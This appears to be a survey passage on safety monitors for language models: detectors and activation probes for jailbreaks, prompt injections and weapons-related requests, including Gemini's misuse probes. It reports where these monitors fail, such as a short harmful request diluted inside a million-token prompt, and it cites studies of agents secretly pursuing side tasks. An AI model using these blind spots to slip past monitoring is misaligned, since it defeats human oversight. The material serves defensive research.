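Llama Guard did best on direct harmful requests, which it was built to catch, and poorly on injections. The probe's results were more even, but its advantage depended on allowing more false positives. With the probe held to Prompt Guard's false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard caught more attacks than the probe in three of the four categories it could process. In an online account of the work, Fomin describes the probe's false positive rate as still quite high and recommends using the probe as one part of a larger system.

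The judge did poorly on indirect injections partly because of its instructions. On a smaller set of prompts, adding three worked examples raised its detection rate from 11.0% to 46.0%. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false positive rate. Telling the judge to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but it then flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

These systems differ in training data, features and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to doing so by testing 15 released detectors on indirect injections. The detectors had to find attacks in tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents at work. The table shows the share of attacks that six of the detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

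| Detector | Parameters | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 184M | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 184M | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 71M | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 279M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 308M | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

Detector size does not explain the results. The larger Prompt Guard 2 did better than the smaller one only on AgentDojo, and Prismor, the largest detector, caught few attacks on two of the three benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard are the same size and both fine-tune a DeBERTa model, yet their detection rates on BIPIA differ by 94 points.

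PIGuard's public training data contains 1,116 examples from BIPIA. They include none of the test's attack strings, but their emails, tables and code have the same form as those in the test. To separate the effect of the attack text from that of the surrounding text, Liu placed 62 attacks from InjecAgent in τ-bench's tool outputs. PIGuard's training data included 53 of these attacks, but as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs containing the others, so training on the attack text did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between their attacks and its training data.

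### Harmless prompts from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors, including the linear probe, on four chat models. With curated thresholds, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than the target of 5% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users.

Resetting the threshold on prompts from ToxicChat, another collection from real users, brought false positives back to about 5%. But the linear probe's average detection rate across 12 jailbreak families fell from 77 to 95% with the threshold set on curated prompts to between 40 and 71% with the new one. A detector tested only on curated prompts can therefore seem to have both a high detection rate and few false alarms when it can't achieve both in use.

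The probe also missed some attack families almost entirely, which the average doesn't show. One of them, SAA, adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. At a 1% false positive target, the linear probe caught none of these prompts on any of the four models. A much simpler feature, the text's improbability under a language model, caught all of them on three models. This feature did worse than the probe on average because many jailbreaks use fluent text. For SAA, though, changing the feature helped far more than a better threshold could. The probe's AUC there was only 0.586 on Llama-3-8B.

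Tehabsim and colleagues also changed a detector's reference data but not its method. The detector, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks, then reset the threshold to the same 5% target.

On Llama-3-8B, adding examples of a known attack raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral-7B, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer therefore needs to test every family again after adding such examples, because they can weaken detection of other attacks.

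### Training on related tasks

Fomin also ran a stricter test that held out related datasets together instead of one at a time. Accuracy on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which gives some idea of how much related training data matters. But accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of indirect injections were also held out, so related data did not always help.

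In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied monitors that receive a written description of what to look for. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to answer each classification question with a single token, 1 or 0. One training set contained conversations in which some users wanted help with cyberattacks. The main test used transcripts of AI agents, some of which had secretly done a task nobody requested.

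Training on the cyberattack conversations produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. Less similar training tasks transferred less. When only a few agent transcripts were available, adding cyberattack data continued to help even at 14 times the amount. Training also raised Qwen3-8B's AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before giving a score, although its training had contained no reasoning.

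Because these monitors were fine-tuned, the gain can't be credited to features or readout alone. But the written question also gives them a definition of what counts as malicious, which Fomin's probe has to infer from its training examples.

Training can still make the model ignore that definition. After learning to detect cyberattacks, the model also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, even when asked only about cyberattacks. When asked whether the user was French, it answered yes for harmful cyber requests, which it had not done before training. Martin and Roger connect both errors to shortcut learning, since the model had inferred its task from the training examples.

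Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected these errors, with a small loss of accuracy on the original task. Each classification example supplied only one token to learn from, while an ordinary instruction supplied thousands, so the classification examples had little influence when the two were shuffled together. Training on classification first preserved most of the benefit in models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Martin and Roger tested only a few tasks, almost entirely with Qwen3 models, so the 75% figure may not apply to other pairs of domains.

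## Changing the representation and keeping the readout

Martin and Roger gave their monitors a written description of what to look for, but they also fine-tuned the whole language model. In prompted probing, a developer instead leaves the model frozen, appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text, and trains a linear probe on the hidden state that follows the question.

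These language models process text from left to right, so appending a question leaves the hidden states of the earlier words unchanged. The model computes the hidden states of the question's tokens from both the text and the question. The probe gets a different representation of the same text, while the model's weights, the training labels and the form of the readout stay fixed.

### A question at the end of the text

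*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared probes on GPT-4o with and without such a question. The four tasks were detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, spotting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Both probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state, about three quarters of the way through the model. The question called for a yes or no answer, but the probe used only the hidden state.

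The question helped less as the number of labelled training examples grew. Tillman and Mossing suggest that a question about violence makes the model gather information about violence at the final token. A linear probe then needs fewer examples to find it, as the description-length account of learning would predict.

Tillman and Mossing also tried a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features. They took each feature's highest value in the text, then trained a linear probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as prompted probing, but the two differed more on unfamiliar data. They trained on English and tested on other languages, and also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. They did this for two categories of harm, which made four tests. Compared with plain probes that did equally well on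 familiar data, the sparse features did worse in two of the four tests, while prompted probes did as well or better in all four. Combining the two methods added little.

The comparison is flawed because only the prompted version turned each conversation into plain text inside a single user message, so some of the gain may come from this reformatting. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best results on harassment and violence.

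### A ladder of suffixes

A question adds extra tokens, an instruction to pay attention, a demand for a decision, and the name of a category. *Prompted to Discriminate*, by David and Fomin, separates these elements with seven suffixes of similar length. The test covers 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and holds out one dataset at a time. The probe ranks each held-out dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts, so AUC can be computed even for datasets with only one class.

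Without a suffix, the average AUC was 0.897 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.942 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.917 on Gemma-4-12B. The table shows the change in points, where one point is 0.01 AUC.

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Tells the model to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Asks for a decision, in ordinary prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
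| Asks for a class based on grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Asks for a class based on length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Asks for class A or B, undefined | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Asks for malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels A and B did almost as well as "malicious" and "benign" on Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking and that the named criterion adds nothing. But a request in the same format to classify by length lowered AUC on Llama, so the criterion can still matter.

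The choice of suffix mattered a great deal when the threshold was set strictly, to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The Llama probe then caught an average of 30.9% of malicious prompts when no suffix was added, 22.5% with A and B, and 50.5% with the real classes. On Gemma the rates were 17.8%, 35.3% and 42.0%. A developer comparing suffixes by AUC alone would see little reason to prefer the real classes.

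The gains were also uneven. On Llama, two of the nine datasets, Deepset and HarmBench, accounted for 61% of the average improvement from the malicious/benign suffix. On Qwen, that suffix raised AUC on only six of the nine datasets. Qwen had less room to improve because its baseline was already 0.942, but this may not fully explain the result. David and Fomin found only a weak link between baseline and gain within Qwen, and they ran Qwen, unlike Llama, in its reasoning mode.

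### A neutral suffix as the baseline

Any suffix moves the probe away from the end of the user's message, which can help on its own. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) shows why with ordinary typing errors. A typo rotates the hidden state at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees, and most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. A few errors near the end of a prompt cut a linear probe's detection rate by 12.0 points at 1% false positives. A network with a hidden layer lost 12.5 points at the same token, while a linear probe trained on the end of a neutral suffix lost only 0.6.

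That test used familiar data, but a neutral suffix also helped on held-out datasets, where it raised a linear probe's accuracy on Llama from 77.5% to 81.5%. Without a suffix, two more flexible readouts that pool the whole message reached 81.0% and 82.1%. Using a different hidden state thus made the linear probe about as accurate as these larger readouts.

A fair test of a classification request therefore compares it with a neutral suffix. *Prompted to Discriminate* uses an instruction to read carefully as its neutral suffix. The A/B and malicious/benign suffixes beat it in 38 of 52 comparisons across models and datasets. On Llama, the malicious/benign suffix had a median advantage of 1.8 points and an average advantage of 4.3. The average was higher mainly because the neutral suffix did badly on Mosscap, the password dataset, where AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.634. On Deepset and HarmBench, the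 two datasets with the largest gains, the neutral suffix produced about three quarters of the improvement. On Qwen, the malicious/benign suffix beat the neutral one on only four of nine datasets.

At 1% false positives, adding a neutral suffix raised detection for Llama by 8.4 points in David and colleagues' test but lowered it by 9.1 points in the later paper's test. The two tests used different datasets and different harmless prompts to set the threshold. The first took those prompts from the held-out dataset itself, and the second took them from the shared pool. Neither result gives a dependable estimate of what a neutral suffix would do for a new monitor.

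### The same suffix with five readouts

If a suffix improves the representation, it should help more than one kind of readout. David and Fomin tested this with four readouts that pool many tokens, which are described later alongside Google's probes for Gemini. The table shows AUC without a suffix and with the malicious/benign suffix. The first row is the linear probe from the ladder.

| Readout | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
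|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 0.897 → 0.936 | 0.942 → 0.947 | 0.917 → 0.949 |
| Mean | 0.920 → 0.938 | 0.947 → 0.952 | 0.909 → 0.933 |
| Network at each token, then pooling | 0.934 → 0.952 | 0.951 → 0.958 | 0.931 → 0.950 |
| Attention | 0.928 → 0.953 | 0.946 → 0.953 | 0.936 → 0.956 |
| Several maxima | 0.929 → 0.942 | 0.950 → 0.952 | 0.908 → 0.954 |

Every readout improved on every model at these layers. AUC rose in 110 of 120 combinations of five suffixes, four pooling readouts, three models and two layers per model. David and Fomin take this as evidence that the gain comes from the representation rather than from one type of probe.

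The table supports that, but it also shows that changing the readout had an effect of similar size. Without a suffix, the gap between the best and worst readout was 3.7 points on Llama, 0.9 on Qwen and 2.8 on Gemma. Adding the suffix raised AUC by 1.3 to 3.9 points on Llama, 0.2 to 0.7 on Qwen and 1.9 to 4.6 on Gemma. Making both changes did best, and on Llama a pooling readout without a suffix did about as well as the single-token probe with one.

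The count of 110 is also weak evidence about classification requests in particular, since 48 of the 120 combinations used the ocean fact or the instruction to read carefully instead. The ocean fact raised AUC by an average of 0.92 points across all pooling readouts, models and layers, and the malicious/benign suffix raised it by 1.25. The 120 combinations are also not independent, because they share the same nine malicious datasets and three models.

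The best suffix also changed with the readout. The request to classify by length lowered AUC for the single-token probe on Llama, yet it gave the readout with several maxima its best result, 0.958. With attention pooling at an earlier layer of Qwen, every suffix made the probe worse. Different readouts seem to use different parts of what a suffix adds, since the ranking of suffixes would be much the same for every readout if a suffix simply made the representation better.

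### Directions that line up across sources

David and Fomin also examined why a suffix helps on new datasets. For each source of malicious prompts, they subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of malicious ones. On Gemma without a suffix, these directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. A direction computed from all sources but one separated the remaining source from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.74. With a classification suffix, the average cosine was 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees, and the AUC rose to about 0.93.

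This is a much larger gain than the 3.2 points for the trained probe on the same model. Logistic regression learns which directions to ignore, which the difference between averages does not, and it already had an AUC of 0.917 without a suffix. Training the readout had therefore made up for most of the weakness that the simpler method exposed. Any suffix, including the ocean fact, produced the rise to about 0.93, so the request to classify can't have caused it.

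Alignment does not explain the results on Llama either. Llama's directions already transferred between sources with an AUC of 0.93 before any suffix was added, yet its trained probe gained 3.82 points, the most of the three models.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a similar dependence on wording in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of phrases that announced either a test or ordinary use. Directions computed from different tasks with the same phrases had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions computed with different phrases. The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested than smaller ones. These results suggest that a probe trained with one wording may fail with another, although the experiment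 varied the phrases around the examples that define the direction, which differs from adding one suffix to every prompt.

### When the question matters less

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained deception probes on about 153,000 transcripts with many different follow-up questions. They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a side task. After each action an agent took, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

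Changing the question shifted a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with at least 9 billion. Training on varied questions may have reduced this effect, although it was still large on the smallest model. On the larger models, four readouts of different capacity had AUCs within 0.05 of each other, so neither the question nor the readout mattered much.

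Kimi K3 was an exception. On that model, a linear readout had an AUC of 0.89, and a network with a hidden layer had 0.94 using the same token. Two readouts that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98. Adding the hidden layer mainly increases capacity, and it improved performance on data unlike the training set. The readouts that combine tokens and layers also use more hidden states, so their further gain can't be attributed to capacity alone.

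More parameters do not help if the readout lacks the relevant tokens. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) tested methods for finding personal information hidden in long documents. A network with 8.4 million trained parameters, given one vector per document, was right 72% of the time. A linear readout after a learned suffix token was right every time with 8,200 trained parameters. This worked because a frozen layer of the model let that token draw on the whole document. The test had only 100 documents, all built the same way as the training set.

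### Training the encoder and dropping the classifier

A suffix leaves the language model's weights alone. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, changed the representation by training it. They started from a small text encoder and showed it pairs of prompts, some with the same label and some with different labels. Training minimised

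log(1 + Σ exp[λ(s_n − s_p)]),

where s_p is the similarity of a pair with the same label, s_n is the similarity of a mixed pair, and the sum runs over combinations of the two. The constant λ sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as prompts with the same label move together and prompts with different labels move apart.

Qiu and Li then replaced the usual logistic regression with distances. They grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. If a new prompt lies at distance d_h from the nearest harmful prototype and d_b from the nearest harmless one, its score is

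σ((d_b − d_h)/T),

where T controls how sharply the score changes. With distances of 0.2 and 0.5 and T = 0.1, the score is σ(3), or 0.95. The method skips the separate labelled set that trains the classifier, which was 36,000 examples for the three larger datasets.

On familiar data, prototypes were 0.30 points less accurate than logistic regression on both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, where logistic regression scored 94.43% and 95.54%. The gap was 1.76 points on BeaverTails, a set of questions with answers, and 5.6 points on complete prompts from TomGibbs, a smaller dataset. Changing the encoder had a larger effect. Across the four datasets, contrastive training raised accuracy by 3.75 to 12.59 points for logistic regression and by 9.14 to 17.97 points for prototypes.

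As with other fine-tuning, we can't credit these gains to the features alone. With several prototypes per class, the prototype rule can also produce a nonlinear boundary, which logistic regression cannot, so it isn't simply a smaller readout.

The readout still matters when the features get worse. In a further round of training, Qiu and Li pushed different clusters of harmful prompts apart, which made harmful prompts less distinct from harmless ones. On WildGuardMix, AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 with prototypes but only from 0.987 to 0.979 with logistic regression, which can give less weight to unhelpful directions.

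To test performance on unfamiliar data, Qiu and Li trained on each of the four datasets in turn and tested on the other three. Average accuracy over the 12 transfers was 71.92% with prototypes and 70.33% with logistic regression. The average AUCs were almost equal, at 0.769 and 0.764. Prototypes flagged 32.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 47.3% for logistic regression, but missed 26.1% of harmful ones, compared with 16.7%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore probably comes from where the threshold fell.

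Most of the advantage also comes from one source. Prototypes were 5.7 points more accurate on average after training on TomGibbs, the smallest dataset, but only 0.2 points after training on the other three. The two transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak have some prompts in both the training and test data. Excluding these transfers raises the average advantage from 1.59 to 1.92 points.

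The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of readout. On WildGuardMix, logistic regression reached 74.3% after training on BeaverTails and 57.3% after training on TomGibbs. Qiu and Li did not run the transfers with the original encoder, so it is unclear whether contrastive training's large benefit on familiar data carries over to new datasets.

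## Gemini's misuse probes and the form of the readout

The strongest evidence that the readout matters comes from a different kind of shift, from short prompts to very long ones. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the probes used the same hidden states, from a layer halfway through the model, and differed only in the readout.

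The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. For the main test, the researchers surrounded other short requests, harmful and harmless, with code from whole repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. Each probe's threshold also came from short prompts, so both the weights and the threshold had to work on far longer texts. The findings shaped the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

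### From token scores to a single score

Let x_j be the hidden state of token j. The simplest readout, a linear probe with weights w and mean pooling, averages the token scores w·x_j.

The other main readouts first pass each hidden state through a small network with two layers of 100 units, which turns x_j into a shorter vector y_j. They then use several heads, ten by default. Each head h has a value vector v_h, which gives token j the score v_h·y_j. With attention pooling, the head also has a query vector q_h, which sets the token's weight:

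f = Σ_h Σ_j a_hj (v_h·y_j), where a_hj = exp(q_h·y_j) / Σ_i exp(q_h·y_i).

With maximum pooling, each head keeps only its highest-scoring token:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Rolling attention combines the two. For every run of ten neighbouring tokens, it takes the attention-weighted average of their scores, then keeps the highest average. For a single head, with t as the last token of the window,

f = max_t [Σ_j a_j (v·y_j) / Σ_j a_j], where j runs from t − 9 to t.

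David and Fomin's four pooling readouts, all of which improved with a classification suffix, are variations on these forms.

### How a long text hides a short request

Suppose a million-token prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens. Each token in the request scores 5, and every other token scores −0.5. The mean is

(100 × 5 − 999,900 × 0.5) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.499.

The request raises the mean by only 0.00055. The means of harmless texts probably vary by much more than that, so lowering the threshold would not help. But the highest-scoring ten-token window still averages 5.

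Attention can fail in the same way. Suppose the query vector gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, which corresponds to a difference of 5 in q·y. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request gets 94% of the weight and the score is 4.7. In the million-token prompt, it gets 1.5% and the score is −0.42. Each harmful token would need about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one to bring that score above zero. In the short prompt, 0.9 times would be enough, so training on short prompts does little to make the readout learn such a large ratio.

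Another way to see the problem is to update the attention score one token at a time, which Kramár and colleagues show is possible without storing earlier hidden states. If A_n is the score after n tokens and s is the score of the next one, then

A_{n+1} = A_n + β(s − A_n),

where β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. As the text gets longer, β shrinks and each new token has less effect.

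### Why a maximum causes false alarms

A maximum avoids dilution, but a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 scores averages about 2.5, and the largest of a million about 4.9. With a threshold of 5, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.003% for a harmless 100-token text and about 25% for a harmless million-token text.

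Averaging over a window reduces this noise. The mean of ten independent scores has 1/√10 the standard deviation of a single score, so the highest ten-token window in a million-token text averages about 1.5, compared with 4.9 for the highest single token. A window inside the harmful request still averages about 5. Neighbouring tokens in real text have correlated scores, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

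### Results on long prompts

The table shows the error rates on long prompts and the overall error, which is a weighted average across all the test sets. False alarm rates on ordinary traffic count ten times as much in this average as rates of missed attacks.

| Readout | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
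| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison of pooling rules. Both are linear probes trained with the mean, but at test time the second takes the highest value of a moving average in which each new token counts for half. This change almost eliminated missed attacks on long prompts but caused many more false alarms, raising the rate on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8.2% to 75.4%. The second probe did slightly worse overall.

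Rolling attention largely avoided both problems. It has the same learned parts as ordinary attention, so its advantage on long prompts comes from how it pools, not from added capacity. The pooling rule used in training also matters. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and switched to a maximum at test time, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A probe trained with the maximum flagged only 7.8% of them.

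The gap between the linear probe and attention is harder to interpret because attention adds the small network as well as a new pooling rule. The training settings also suited larger readouts. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regressions from earlier work. Poor training may explain some of the linear probe's overall error, but it can't explain why the probe missed nearly all the long attacks, because a linear probe with a different pooling rule caught them after the same training.

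On those public tasks, where the training and test data came from the same source, ordinary attention had a median AUC of 0.983 and rolling attention 0.979. Windowed pooling thus had no advantage without a shift in length. It helped less with other shifts, reducing the miss rate from 36% to 26% on multi-turn attacks but only from 43.4% to 42.5% on harmful requests rewritten as stories.

Two probes can have similar overall errors even when they perform very differently on long prompts. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues weighted missed attacks one fifth as heavily as they did later. The overall errors were then 0.94% for attention and 0.88% for rolling attention, even though attention missed 92% of long attacks and rolling attention missed 10%.

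### Adding heads or adding long training prompts

Doubling the number of heads increases capacity without changing the form of the readout. It did not improve overall error in any of the three comparisons.

| Readout | Long harmless prompts flagged, 10 → 20 heads | Overall error, 10 → 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 1.23% → 1.0% | 2.64% → 2.74% |
| Rolling attention, maximum at test time | 1.85% → 6.53% | 2.50% → 4.50% |
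| Maximum | 7.76% → 82.14% | 5.35% → 38.14% |

The formula for maximum pooling may explain why the results in the last row are so bad. It adds up each head's highest token score, which tends to rise with the length of the text. Doubling the number of heads doubles the number of these increases, but the threshold still comes from short prompts. A separate threshold for long prompts might therefore recover some of the lost performance.

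Random variation in training had a much smaller effect than the choice of readout. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the overall error by an average of 0.8 percentage points (median 0.3) compared with a typical starting point. Moving from the linear mean probe to the best readout lowered it by about 4 points. Some readouts that use a maximum at test time varied much more between starting points. This is partly why the team preferred rolling attention to a version with a slightly lower error.

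An automated search reached a similar result. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 readouts, starting from attention. Its early solutions included maximum pooling with learned weights for the heads. The final design had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of rolling attention. The search scored candidate designs on long prompts, though it did not train their weights on them, so its success on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalization.

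Ordinary attention also worked on long prompts once the training data included them. It missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so the readout already had enough capacity. But the hidden states of million-token prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. A developer can therefore solve the length problem by changing the form of pooling or the training data, but not by adding heads to make the readout larger.

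The best probes came close to the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an overall error of 2.04% when prompted to classify the requests itself, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Using the probe but sending its least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large.

### When the evidence is spread across a conversation

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious consequences, such as those in which a user seeks medical advice. This property often depends on the whole conversation, whereas a harmful request hidden in a code repository occupies only a small part of the text. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o.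 The six test datasets included medical records, mental health posts and conversations with tool use, and no text was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

All six readouts scored tokens linearly and differed in how they pooled the scores. Attention, the mean and a softmax average did best. The softmax average weights each token by exp(s_j/5), where s_j is the token's score, so high-scoring tokens count for more. Readouts that used only the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the highest average over 40 tokens were mostly worse than the mean, although they nearly matched the better readouts on a set of medical dialogues.

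This reverses the ranking on Gemini's long prompts. Averaging does little harm when a text is short and the evidence is spread throughout it, while a maximum ignores most of that evidence. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. A maximum would have used only the score for "jammer".

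McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe has a separate vector for the weights, so it has twice as many parameters as the softmax average, but the two performed almost equally well. Attention was slightly ahead on the development data and softmax slightly ahead on the test data. The mean did best with small training sets. Just 32 labelled examples from the datasets used for testing improved the probes considerably, and more than the extra vector did.

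The features also had some effect. An attention probe's average AUC was 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. A classifier based on word counts did much worse, but McKenzie and colleagues had put it at a disadvantage by removing training examples that such a classifier could label too easily from a few words.

### Streaming probes and sensitive vocabulary

For monitors that must judge a response while the model is still writing it, Anthropic has developed probes that reuse the model's hidden states. The moving-average readout in Google's comparison comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on classifiers that need little compute. A later production version, Constitutional Classifiers++, reads several layers and averages token scores over the latest 16 tokens. Both designs score tokens with a linear readout and differ largely in how they pool the scores and which layers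 they read. These practical monitors don't need a large readout, but they don't isolate the effect of capacity.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compared the later design with other readouts for detecting requests about biological and chemical weapons. In Anthropic's version, the training loss is

Σ_t w_t · loss(label, z_t), where w_t is proportional to exp(z_t),

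and z_t is the average score in the window ending at token t. The windows with the highest scores dominate the loss. He and colleagues argue that this encourages the probe to rely on a few alarming words, which also occur in legitimate biology and chemistry.

Their alternative averages the eight highest window scores and applies the loss to that average, so a single stray window has only one eighth of the weight. For harmless conversations only, they also penalize variation among the window scores. On biological conversations, eight windows worked better than four or 16, probably because averaging too few gives stray scores too much weight and averaging too many dilutes the evidence.

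The researchers also changed which part of the model the probe reads. At each layer, an attention block and a feed-forward network each compute an output, which the model adds to a running total called the residual stream. Probes usually read that total, as Google's do, but they can read either output instead. The table compares the effects of the two changes, measured by a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. The pooling column leaves out the variation penalty.

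| Domain and model | Gain from averaging eight windows | Gain from replacing the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Biology, Qwen3-8B | 16.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Biology, Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 2.1 points | 6.6 points |
| Chemistry, Gemma-2-9B | 1.2 points | 10.9 points |

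Pooling mattered more for biology, while the features mattered more for chemistry. For chemistry, some of the gains from pooling were no larger than the variation between training runs. Among the replacements for the residual stream, feed-forward outputs did best for chemistry on all three models, while attention outputs did best for biology on Llama and Gemma.

Google's rolling attention did worse than Anthropic's linear design in five of these six cases, even though it scores each token with a small network. On biological conversations with Llama, it scored 56.5 against 65.4, while averaging eight windows scored 78.8. These conversations averaged only about 3,000 tokens, and the tests contained harmless text full of specialised vocabulary. Keeping only the highest-scoring ten-token window helps when the request is a tiny part of the text, but here it may give too much weight to a technical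 phrase.

He and colleagues also used McKenzie and colleagues' data, whose texts average about 300 tokens. Averaging eight windows had little advantage there. On the medical dialogues, for example, it scored 91.1 with Llama, and the mean scored 98.4. The best pooling rule therefore depends on the length of the text and how the evidence is distributed within it.

A larger backbone helped less than better pooling. On chemistry, going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised the full method's score by 4.3 points, while replacing a softmax average with the full method on the 8B model raised the score by 12.6. Fine-tuning Llama, which also changes the features, added about 90 million parameters. Compared with the 262,000-parameter probe, the fine-tuned model did similarly on biology, worse on chemistry, and better on the general high-stakes data.

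No method solved the vocabulary problem. He and colleagues tested harmless requests that contained the names of dangerous agents, such as a novelist's question about naming a fictional disease. All the probes and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these than on the main biological tests.

### Raising capacity with polynomial terms

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) kept pooling fixed. They averaged each prompt's hidden states into a vector z and trained probes with polynomial terms of increasing degree. A linear probe adds up individual features, a degree-two probe also includes terms for pairs of features, and a degree-three probe adds terms for triples.

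Pairs are enough for the earlier rule "flag the prompt if exactly one of these two features is present". If each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent, then −z₁z₂ is positive exactly when one is present without the other. But a full degree-five polynomial on Gemma-3-27B's 5,376 numbers would need more than 10¹⁸ weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead used

score = w₀ + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·z)^k,

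where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Powers of weighted sums can still represent products. For example, z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²]/4.

They trained the linear part first, froze it and added one degree at a time. The first stage is an ordinary linear probe, and each later stage adds capacity without changing the features or pooling. On Gemma, the number of parameters rises from 5,377 to about 1.38 million. A developer can also save computation by stopping after the early terms when the score is already clear.

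The table shows results on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that also supplied the training data. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (precision). The network has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Backbone | Linear, F1 | Degree five, F1 | Network, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
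| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
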